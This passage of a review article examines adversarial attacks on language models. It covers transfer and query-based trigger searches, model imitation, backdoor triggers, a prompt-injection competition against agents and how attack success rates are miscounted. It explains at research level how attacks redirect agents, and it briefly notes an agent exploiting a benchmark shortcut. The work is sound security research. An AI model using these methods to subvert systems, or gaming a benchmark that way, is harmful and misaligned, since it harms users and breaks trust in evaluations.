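
Word swaps were far harder to find here than in the short reviews of the earlier studies. A paper is long, the attack changes little of it, and technical prose is full of unfamiliar words. BERT-Attack's 50% comes from only eight or nine students, though. BERT-Attack's edits could also change the meaning without being noticed. In a published example, it changed "implicit relation discovery" to the opposite, "explicit relation discovery", which a reader could easily miss.

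Readers also notice added text more easily when it doesn't fit its surroundings. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) covers a different kind of attack, in which the attacker alters the model to react to a planted trigger. The 34 participants picked out the altered text up to 97.1% of the time when the trigger was a sentence that clashed with the rest of the text, but did worse than chance when the trigger was the topic itself.

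Other panels are smaller still. *Q-FAKER* (2025) used four evaluators, and *The Silent Saboteur* (2025) used three annotators to rate attacks on systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The three annotators found the new attack natural in 90% of factual cases, compared with 35% for a method that plants blunt instructions, but there were only 17 factual cases.

### What ratings leave open

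Participants in these studies knew that some texts had been tampered with, or were told to look for signs of it. A diner skimming reviews, or a moderator with hundreds to clear, reads less carefully and may attribute a strange word to a typo or a non-native writer. The studies therefore probably overestimate how often casual readers notice tampering, though they may underestimate how often a moderator does when the account's history or twenty other reviews with the same odd phrase are also visible.

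People also disagree. When ten workers rated the same edit in the study by Morris and colleagues, only about five chose the most common answer on the five-point scale. Even when the average rating is 4, several readers may have thought the meaning had changed. Readers' judgments of original texts are also unreliable, since they suspected about a fifth of these texts of having been altered.

Human ratings can show that a finished text reads badly, but not whether a better attack on the same text exists. They also provide little evidence so far about forcing a generator to write an exact sentence, because none of these studies used that target. Most importantly, they can't show whether it matters that someone notices.

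### Must an attack go unnoticed?

Adversarial edits to text are usually expected either to be hard to see or to leave the meaning unchanged. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes these two requirements. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that attackers have their own reasons to care about human readers. Spam, phishing and fake news have to work on people after they get past a filter, so an edit that garbles the message or makes it look machine-made defeats the attacker's purpose.

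Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that researchers have mixed up several uses of adversarial text, including testing security, evaluating models and producing extra training data. They say security research should start from what real attackers want. They built a simple rule-based attack that pursues those goals, and report that it has more practical value than earlier methods.

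An attacker may well not care whether readers notice that a text has been altered. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who shares a pirated PDF, altered to get past a copyright filter. The people who download it know it has been altered and don't mind, provided they can read it. The user study in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) tests whether people still understand text with altered typography that language models misread.

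An attacker who wants to raise the restaurant's rating on the booking site has no reason to preserve the complaint. Turning it into praise would help them more than replacing words with synonyms, if they could do it without being caught. Researchers require edits to keep the meaning so that they can tell the model made a mistake, but only some attackers share this requirement.

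## Attacks on systems the attacker cannot see inside

Most of the attacks described so far need the model's weights, or at least its token probabilities. An attacker who wants to raise a restaurant's rating usually has neither, because the booking site runs the model on its own servers or pays a company such as OpenAI or Google to run it. The attacker can only submit text and see the result.

That leaves the attacker three options. They can build the attack on an open model and hope it transfers to the closed one, train a copy of the closed model and attack the copy, or repeatedly submit inputs to the closed model and keep the changes that bring its output closer to the target.

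### Building the attack on an open model

A transfer attack works when two models share a weakness, for instance because they learned from similar text. Zou and colleagues built GCG triggers on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, added them to 388 requests that developers train models to refuse, and sent the combined prompts to commercial models of 2023. They counted any reasonable attempt at the request as a success, so the attack aimed for a kind of reply rather than specific wording.

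| Trigger | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Built on Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| At least one of these four works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

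Zou and colleagues suggest that the triggers worked well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. Some of the other high figures come from extra attempts. In the last row, the attacker gets four attempts per request, and for PaLM 2 the researchers drew eight replies and counted a success if any of them qualified. If each reply had the same independent chance of success, 31.7% over eight replies would mean about 5% per reply.

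The attacker also can't tell when to stop searching. Transfer to the commercial models improved during the first half of the 500 search steps and then got worse, even though the loss on the open models kept falling slightly. The later steps probably fitted the trigger to quirks of the open models.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, rebuilt triggers from the same open models and tested them on 13 open models, including the ones the triggers came from. They measured how much the triggers raised the success rate over the same requests without a trigger. Triggers built on Vicuna worked to some extent on Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, but the average rise was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Developers had trained those three on people's or models' preferences between answers, while many of the more vulnerable models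 had learned only from example answers.

Triggers built directly on the preference-trained models didn't transfer reliably either, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat. This result is less informative because many of those triggers barely worked on the model they were built on. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the average rise was 4 percentage points after searches of up to 24 hours. Meade and colleagues say that better triggers may exist and that GCG doesn't find them reliably. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), has a more cautious title.

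Meade and colleagues reproduced the high success rate on GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They give these results little weight, because OpenAI could have patched either model against such triggers, and nobody outside the company knows which filters or hidden instructions it uses with them. A change in the model, a different judge or a weaker trigger could each cause the same drop in success rate.

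Attacks transfer much less often when the attacker wants exact words. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, built triggers that make Vicuna 7B or 13B output particular strings, then tried them on other models. The success rate was zero on all four pairs they tested, including Vicuna 7B to Vicuna 13B and back. T3's texts reached the chosen star rating on a second classifier about half the time, but there were only five possible ratings. To produce an exact string, the second model has to rank the right token first at every step, so a small difference between the models at any step can break the attack.

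### Copying the model first

An attacker can train their own model to imitate the target, which makes the two more alike. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) imitated the online translators of Google, Bing and Systran. They submitted about 4.5 million English sentences, collected the German translations and trained their own translator on the pairs. They estimated that the data cost as little as $10.

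An attacker can copy a translation system using only its translations, without its probabilities. On news text, the copies' BLEU scores were within 0.6 points (out of 100) of the originals'. The attacker doesn't need to know the original's design or training data. In a simulation with a translator the researchers had trained themselves, a copy with a different design, trained on text from a different field, scored 33.8, compared with 34.6 for the original.

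An attacker who has a copy of the system can use the copy's weights and gradients. Wallace and colleagues used a search much like GCG's, with a shortlist of 50 tokens per position. For each of 200 news sentences, they chose a word in the German translation and tried to turn it into its opposite. The attack could not insert the English equivalent of the new word or its synonyms, which rules out many of the false successes that Wu and colleagues later found in other attacks. The last column is the product of the two success rates.

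| System | Success on the copy | Share of those that also worked on the real system | Success on the real system, out of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 19% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 10% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 18% |

The mistranslated temperature that Roth and colleagues use as their example came from this study, and the real Google Translate made the mistake.

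To see how much the copying helped, Wallace and colleagues also built attacks on a translator trained on ordinary public data. These transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, which they describe as about half the rate with the copy. That description fits the word flips less well than a second attack, which looked for nonsense that the system translates as if it were a sensible sentence and transferred from the copy to Google 17.5% of the time. Whichever attack is used for comparison, copying at least roughly doubled the rate, but most attacks that worked on the copy still failed on Google's system.

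An attack transferred much better when it only had to make the translator stop early, rather than write a particular word. Wallace and colleagues looked for one phrase that makes a translator leave out both the phrase and whatever follows it. They found one using their copy of Bing's translator, and the real translator then dropped the unwanted text in 76 of 100 test inputs.

The service can make copying less useful by choosing, among several good translations, the one that would most mislead a copy in training. In a simulation, this lowered the transfer rate of the nonsense attack from 38% to 27%, but also somewhat reduced the quality of the service's translations. The defense could not have lowered the rate to zero, since attacks transferred 11.5% of the time between two translators trained on separate halves of the same data. All these figures are from 2020, when the services ran on older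 systems.

### Searching with queries

At each step of GCG, the attacker needs the model's weights only to compute the gradient that shortlists swaps. Choosing the best swap on the shortlist requires only the probability the model gives the target text, and some companies have let customers see token probabilities.

Hayase and colleagues therefore kept the second part and replaced the first. Their search makes thousands of variants of the best trigger so far, each with one random token changed, and scores them all on an open model, Mistral 7B. It sends only the 32 most promising to the closed model. The open model doesn't have to share the closed model's weakness, since a bad suggestion only wastes one query.

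They tested the search on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a version of GPT-3.5 that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. The targets were the 574 exact strings that Zou and colleagues had collected, and the triggers were 20 tokens long. The search succeeded on 79.6% of targets with at most 10 cents of queries per target, and on 86.0% with at most 20 cents.

Those rates depend heavily on the starting point. The search began with the target, repeated until the trigger was full, and for 161 of the strings GPT-3.5 continued the repetition, so no search was necessary. Of the other 413, the search solved about 72% for 10 cents or less. When Hayase and colleagues started from random tokens instead, they solved only 2 of the first 20 targets. The GPT-5.5 agent in the *Claudini* benchmark found the same shortcut, but that benchmark's researchers disallowed it.

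Whether planting the target phrase in the input should count as a successful attack depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. If a review contains "Best noodles in town" six times and its summary ends with that phrase, the attack has succeeded for the restaurant, but this is little evidence of whether a model can be made to produce text that its input doesn't contain.

The attack produced targets of 20 tokens or fewer 97.9% of the time and longer ones much less often, which fits the counting argument. Hayase and colleagues reran the attack on the 39 failed targets longer than 20 tokens, using 40-token triggers and a larger budget. All 39 attempts succeeded, at an average cost of 41 cents.

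About 90% of the successful triggers worked again when the researchers resubmitted them. GPT-3.5's probabilities changed slightly between queries even with all settings fixed, so a trigger that barely succeeds once can fail the next time it is used.

Hayase and colleagues also measured how much queries help on open models, where they could run many more of them. A search against Vicuna 7B, guided by Vicuna 13B, produced 38.8% of the exact target strings, compared with zero for triggers transferred without queries. They also tried the search without a second model. This version tests one random token swap at each position, finds the position where the loss fell most, and runs the rest of its tests there. It uses no gradients and was still about 30% more efficient than ordinary GCG.

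The company can block this attack by revealing less about token probabilities. In 2023 OpenAI's service displayed only the five most likely tokens, but customers could raise any token's score by a known amount. The researchers used this to get a target token into the top five and calculate its original probability. OpenAI blocked this technique in March 2024, though a slower and much more expensive method still worked that May. Without probabilities, an attacker trying to elicit an exact string cannot measure progress until the whole string appears.

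### A contest to redirect agents

People can search for a working attack without seeing the model's probabilities. With prompt injection, they can read the model's reply and rewrite the planted instruction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of this. Gray Swan, a security company, ran the test as a competition with government AI institutes in the UK and the US and several model developers. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes.

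In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent was partway through a task for a user. The attacker controlled one passage that the agent would read, such as an email, a customer review or a comment in a code file, and had to make the agent take one specific action. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the text of a marketing email has to make the assistant mark a different email as read and leave it out of its summary. The agent's final message also had to give no sign of the attack. A program checked the action and a language model graded the message, except in nine scenarios that used only one of these checks.

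This is a targeted attack in the strict sense, because the attacker must cause one specified action and any other misbehaviour counts as a failure. The test also favours the attacker, because participants saw the whole conversation up to that point, which an outsider planting a review would not see.

Participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for a verdict, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of all attempts, or 12.8% of those submitted. Dziemian and colleagues report success rates by model as a share of all attempts. These ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3% and Kimi K2 at 4.8%. Participants found at least one working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 of the scenarios that counted towards the results, and on Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

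These rates depend on both the model's resistance and the skill and persistence of its attackers. To separate these factors, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B, now the weakest model, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 2.5% against Opus 4.5, still the strongest. They succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition.

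The replays also show that written instructions can transfer far better than GCG's triggers. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus. One template, with small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Models learn to follow the same kinds of instructions, whereas a string of gibberish may work only because of one model's weights.

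But many successful attacks failed when the researchers replayed them on the same model. Most of the models ran with their reasoning mode off. In the one comparison available, Kimi K2 was slightly more resistant with reasoning on: attacks had a 30% success rate, compared with 35% when it was off.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, because the attackers had so much information. The bound holds only for attackers of similar ability. OpenAI later trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models and ran it against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of the competition. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants.

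### The developers' own figures

Companies now publish prompt injection success rates when they release a model. These rates depend heavily on the number of attempts and the agent's task.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
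| Claude Opus 5 (mid-2026) | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

Anthropic released the figures in all three rows. The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the second from VentureBeat, and the third from The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on this benchmark, about nine times the 0.5% rate in the competition, because the benchmark uses attacks already known to be strong while the competition also counted everyone's failed drafts. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, so attackers can achieve some goals in a few attempts but fail at others even after many.

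An attack's success can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat describes 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, all of which failed. On a graphical interface, attacks on the same model succeeded in 57.1% of tests by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards.

Anthropic says Opus 5's largest agent-safety gains over its predecessor were in resisting prompt injection. On the benchmark in the last row, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When Opus 5 worked in a web browser, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, none succeeded in 129 scenarios after Anthropic added one program that scans what the model reads and another that blocks dangerous actions. Zero successes in 129 scenarios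 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios are typical of real attacks.

Reported success rates may not be typical, since an attacker can study the defences. Attacks adapted to a particular defence succeed far more often than fixed ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used adapted attacks to get past 12 defences.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time when they arrived directly in the chat, and 3.77% of the time on average when they arrived inside content the agent was processing. The average for attacks inside content was slightly lower for the Terra and Luna versions. Sol's 3.77% does not contradict the 20.0% in Anthropic's comparison, because the two figures come from different attacks and different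 numbers of attempts.

### Products in everyday use

Some attacks target the finished product as well as the model inside it. Users made Google Translate answer a question, and Zou and colleagues obtained replies from the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Dziemian and colleagues cite a series of injections that security researchers demonstrated on products between 2024 and 2025.

Each case shows that someone got a chosen output from a working product at least once. None gives a success rate, because people publish the attempt that worked and rarely count the earlier ones. The known cases also can't show how common such attacks are, since someone who has secretly raised a restaurant's rating has good reason not to publish the method. Repeating a published attack gives little further evidence, because a failure may mean that the company has fixed the weakness or replaced the model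 without announcing it, or that the attack works only some of the time.

Prizes lead attackers to disclose more of their successful attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Gray Swan has run its competition repeatedly through August 2026, and describes a new three-week public contest with large prizes for injections against agents as companies deploy them. Its participants will still be volunteers who choose which product to attack and when to give up.

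## Why reported success rates are hard to compare

In the Gray Swan competition, attackers succeeded in 8.5% of their attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and at least once in every scenario that counted. A paper could report either 8.5% or 100% as the attack success rate. Papers also differ in which inputs they count and in who decides whether an output is a success.

### Several quantities under one name

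Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to give five complaints five-star labels and tries three triggers on each. A program can read the labels, so nobody has to judge whether each attempt succeeded.

| Trigger | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Review 4 | Review 5 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 60% |
| B | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | 40% |
| C | Yes | No | No | No | No | 20% |

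The average trigger succeeds on 40% of the reviews and the best one on 60%. An attacker who can try all three triggers on each review gets five stars for 80% of the reviews. If the classifier already gave review 1 five stars before the attack, a targeted success rate should exclude that review, and the three figures become 25%, 50% and 75%. The same 15 tests can therefore give six different success rates.

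The gaps can be much larger in real tests. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran 36 variants of one attack on Mistral-7B with 100 requests. The best variant succeeded on 81 requests and the average variant on about 16, but every request succeeded with at least one variant. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best variant succeeded on 17 requests and the average variant on fewer than three, while 43 requests succeeded with at least one variant. The average is the least stable of the three figures, because adding ten useless variants would lower it and leave the other two unchanged.

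Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, list six quantities that papers call the attack success rate. Papers also use more specific names inconsistently. In one well-known paper, "Top-1" means that at least one of many tries succeeded, and in another it means the success rate of the best single template. The best template will usually do worse on new inputs than on the ones used to choose it, so the reported rate also depends on which inputs researchers measured it on.

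### The best of 392 replies

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat that reported success rates of 0.89 for a new method and 0.31 for GCG. The new method generated 392 replies to each request, eight under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its tokens. A scoring model chose the most promising reply, and the request counted as a success if that reply passed the judge. GCG ran for 500 steps and then generated a single reply.

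If one reply succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $K$ replies succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is $1 - 0.99^{392} = 0.98$. A request that the model grants once in a hundred tries will therefore almost certainly count as a success. The published figures don't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken them to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. A fairer comparison would have tested 392 of the 500 triggers that GCG went through during its search, instead of only the last one.

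A rerun of the experiment drew 49 replies under every setting. A single reply succeeded about 20% of the time on the 13B model, except at the highest temperatures, where the model picks its tokens most randomly. But the success rate for the best of 49 replies rose steadily with temperature. Both results can hold because an average of 20% can arise in different ways. If the model always grants 20 requests out of 100 and never grants the others, the rate stays at 20% even with 49 replies. If it grants each of the 100 requests one time in five, the best of 49 succeeds almost every time. Higher temperatures moved the model towards the second pattern, with fewer requests that it never granted.

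Repeating a request many times can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, sampled 50 replies to each at a very high temperature, and got a success rate of 0.83 by counting the best reply. An earlier study tested 17 attack methods on the same requests, also counting the best of about 50 tries. On this model, its best method scored 0.88 and most scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but if a method can't clearly beat plain repetition, its success rate is not evidence that its changes to the input have any effect.

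The formula assumes that every goal is equally hard, which is rarely true. The *Technical Blog* of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes a test in which an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, read planted instructions for five tasks. The average success rate was 57% on one try and only 80% after 25 tries because, as in the tests on Claude Opus 4.5, repetition hardly helps with goals that the attack almost never achieves. An average hides these differences between tasks and gives an innocuous email the same weight as the theft of a user's files.

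### What judge errors do to a rate

Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. The judge accepts a share TPR of the real successes (the true-positive rate) and a share FPR of the failures (the false-positive rate). Real successes contribute $\text{TPR} \times \alpha$ to the reported rate and failures contribute $\text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$, so

$$\text{expected rate} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

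The reported rate equals the true one for every attack only if the judge makes no mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two equally vulnerable systems, each with a true success rate of 0.5, and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. The systems nevertheless score 0.46 and 0.60. Those figures imply the following error rates:

| System | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Expected rate |
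|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.16 | $0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46$ |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | $0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60$ |

A judge can make the same number of mistakes on two systems and still distort the comparison. If it mostly rejects real successes on system A and mostly accepts failures on system B, B will look weaker. Real judges can also disagree about which system is weaker. In one published test that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

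False positives inflate a reported success rate most when the attack rarely works. With a true success rate of 2%, a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, the expected reported rate is $0.018 + 0.049$, or 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the reported successes are false. The share of false successes can be even higher. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people read 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had counted as successes and agreed with it on 1,437, or 22%. Four other judges did little better than chance at separating the real successes from the false ones. This test was hard, though, because it left out every reply the original judge had rejected, including all the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right.

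Drawing more replies per request gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, as well as the model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that if a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failures, and its mistakes are independent, it will credit an attack that never works with success on 39.5% of goals when each goal gets 50 tries. Such mistakes may account for some of the 0.83 for unaltered requests, because a very high temperature produces a lot of garbled text. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that draws the most replies (up to 10,000 per request) had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after each rate was multiplied by the share of reported successes that people confirmed.

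A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For the two systems above, this gives $(0.46 - 0.16)/0.60$ and $(0.60 - 0.30)/0.60$, both equal to 0.5. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate the error rates from a human-labelled sample and carry the uncertainty through to the result. If a judge has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, a reported rate of 30% corresponds to a true rate of zero. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labelled examples would be enough in that case for a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points, provided the judge has scored a very large number of replies.

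The correction is unreliable when the judge is poor. If the judge accepts 55% of successes and 45% of failures, the denominator is 0.1, so a chance error of two points in the reported rate becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes this instability and notes that reusing one set of error rates across models assumes the judge makes the same mistakes on all of them. That assumption does not hold for Systems A and B.

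### One method, three rates

The correction also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attack methods on three small open models, using 50 requests of the kind developers train models to refuse, and scored the results with three judges. The first counts a reply as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second is a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers. The third is a language model that uses a written rubric to check whether the reply is specific and convincing. The table gives the results on Llama 2 7B for GCG, two other methods (here A and B), and the requests without an attack.

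| What the model received | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 92% | 50% | 2% |
| Method B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| GCG | 34% | 4% | 18% |
| Unaltered request, one reply | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unaltered request, best of 100 replies | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Across the three models, method A ranked first of the eight methods under two of the judges and last under the rubric. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 replies chosen for scoring only restated the request, so they contained no refusal phrases but gave no help. Method B, however, scored 30% under the rubric and 0% under the classifier, so the rubric was not always the strictest judge.

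Drawing 100 replies to the unaltered requests at an ordinary temperature gave a higher success rate than all eight methods under every judge. Some of the replies that passed were incoherent. Nguyen and colleagues checked the passing replies by hand and found a real success for about 42% of the requests, close to the 50% measured with the rubric, though they call their figure an informal estimate.

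The number of replies each method can draw can also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, under the rubric, another method, C, succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 replies, while method B succeeded on 32% with one. When both could draw up to five, B rose to 66% and C fell to 16%. The change also cut C's search from five starting points to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole drop.

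These results come from a single run with 50 requests, and nobody checked the rubric judge against careful human labels. The judges also didn't always evaluate the same reply. When a method produced several replies, the refusal-phrase judge counted a success if any of them passed, while the classifier was given only the one a scoring model picked.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gave eight judges the same 1,040 replies, which GCG had drawn from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The resulting success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight judges rejected 918 of the replies and accepted ten. They split over the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that a human reader counted as successes. The judges mostly agreed about refusals, which made up most of the replies, so the success rates depended largely on the few replies they disputed.

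Two of the judges also disagreed about which model was easier to attack. One gave Llama 2 a success rate of 4.4% and Llama 3 a rate of 1.9%, mostly because it missed successes that involved false news or reviews. The other gave them 3.5% and 7.7%, mostly because it flagged refusals that mentioned a dangerous subject. The human reader's figures were 4.2% and 5.0%, too close to rank the models. That reader was one of the researchers, so even the human standard depends on one person's judgment.

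The success rate also depends on the cutoff. When a judge scored replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Large differences between attacks, however, held across judges. Wan and colleagues also tested a much stronger attack, which beat GCG by 58 to 91 points under all eight judges.

### Targets that need no judge

A program can check whether a classifier gave five stars or whether a reply is exactly "Best noodles in town". Such a check has a true-positive rate of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0, so the reported success rate equals the true one. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, contrast this with targets defined by describing a behaviour, where raters may disagree and many replies fall between a refusal and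 a full answer. If a summary calls the restaurant "fine for the price", one reader might count it as a recommendation and another might not. *Position* (2025) argues that research on attacking language models is making no progress, and likewise finds that the problems it studies are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate than the older ones.

Even when a program can check whether an attack hit its target, researchers have to decide what counts as success. If the target is an exact string, they must specify whether it has to be the whole reply or only its opening. Checking for a keyword is less reliable, because a model can mention a false answer while rejecting it, or a translator can produce the keyword correctly because the attacker put its equivalent in the source text. When an attack edits an existing review, someone also has to judge whether the edited text still deserves its original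 label. When an attack uses a gibberish trigger and an exact target, no one has to judge the input or the output, so the compute-matched tests with random strings are among the easiest results to compare.

Checkable targets are less relevant because attackers usually want a recommendation rather than one particular sentence. Schwinn and colleagues propose simple, measurable targets as a complement to the broader tests, not a replacement. Repeated tries still raise the success rate when the target is checkable. An exact string with a 1% chance of appearing in each reply has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 392 tries.

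### What a study has to state

Many papers leave out what a reader would need. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of the harm they were measuring and only five developed their own. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of the success rate were often ambiguous and that the published code often left out the calculation. A rate is usable only if the study states:

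- the target and the rule for success, including whether the output must match exactly, contain the target or only begin with it
- which inputs it counts, and whether it leaves out those that gave the target, or a wrong answer, before any attack
- how many replies each goal got, when the search stopped, and whether one success among them was enough
- the rate for unaltered inputs with the same number of replies and the same settings
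- the model's exact version, its temperature and any hidden instructions
- whether the attacker built one trigger for all inputs or one for each, and whether the test inputs were new
- what the attacker could see, how much computation the search used, and which limits on the text applied
- every variant tried, with the average, the best and the share of goals that at least one variant met
- the judge's version, instructions and cutoff, whether the same judge also guided the search, and how often it errs on a hand-labelled sample for each model and attack
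- the number of inputs and the variation between complete runs

A 50% success rate measured on 50 inputs has a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction from chance alone. Wan and colleagues suggest scoring comparisons with more than one judge, which takes little extra work once the replies have been generated. Publishing the replies would let others rescore them.

### What a high rate still proves

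A verified success still counts even when the reported success rate is flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt tests that serve as an "existence proof", which aim to find an example of a failure rather than measure how common it is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about capability. One reproduced failure shows that a model can produce the output, while no number of failed attacks can show that it can't. An attacker who can resubmit a review without limit needs only one success, so the best-of-many rate may be the right one for a booking site to worry about.

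A high success rate is enough to show that an attack works when its target is an exact string, but when the target is a described behaviour, somebody has to read the replies. If an attack gets 392 tries at each target and needs only one accepted reply, a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failures could produce a 98% success rate even if every try failed.

Failed attacks can also be strong evidence against a common weakness, but not against a rare one. If an attack worked on 1% of inputs, 520 independent attempts would all fail only 0.5% of the time. If it worked on one input in 100,000, they would all fail 99.5% of the time. Both calculations apply only to the attack tested. Kaur stresses that a success rate depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling together, so a better attack can change the rate without any change in the model.
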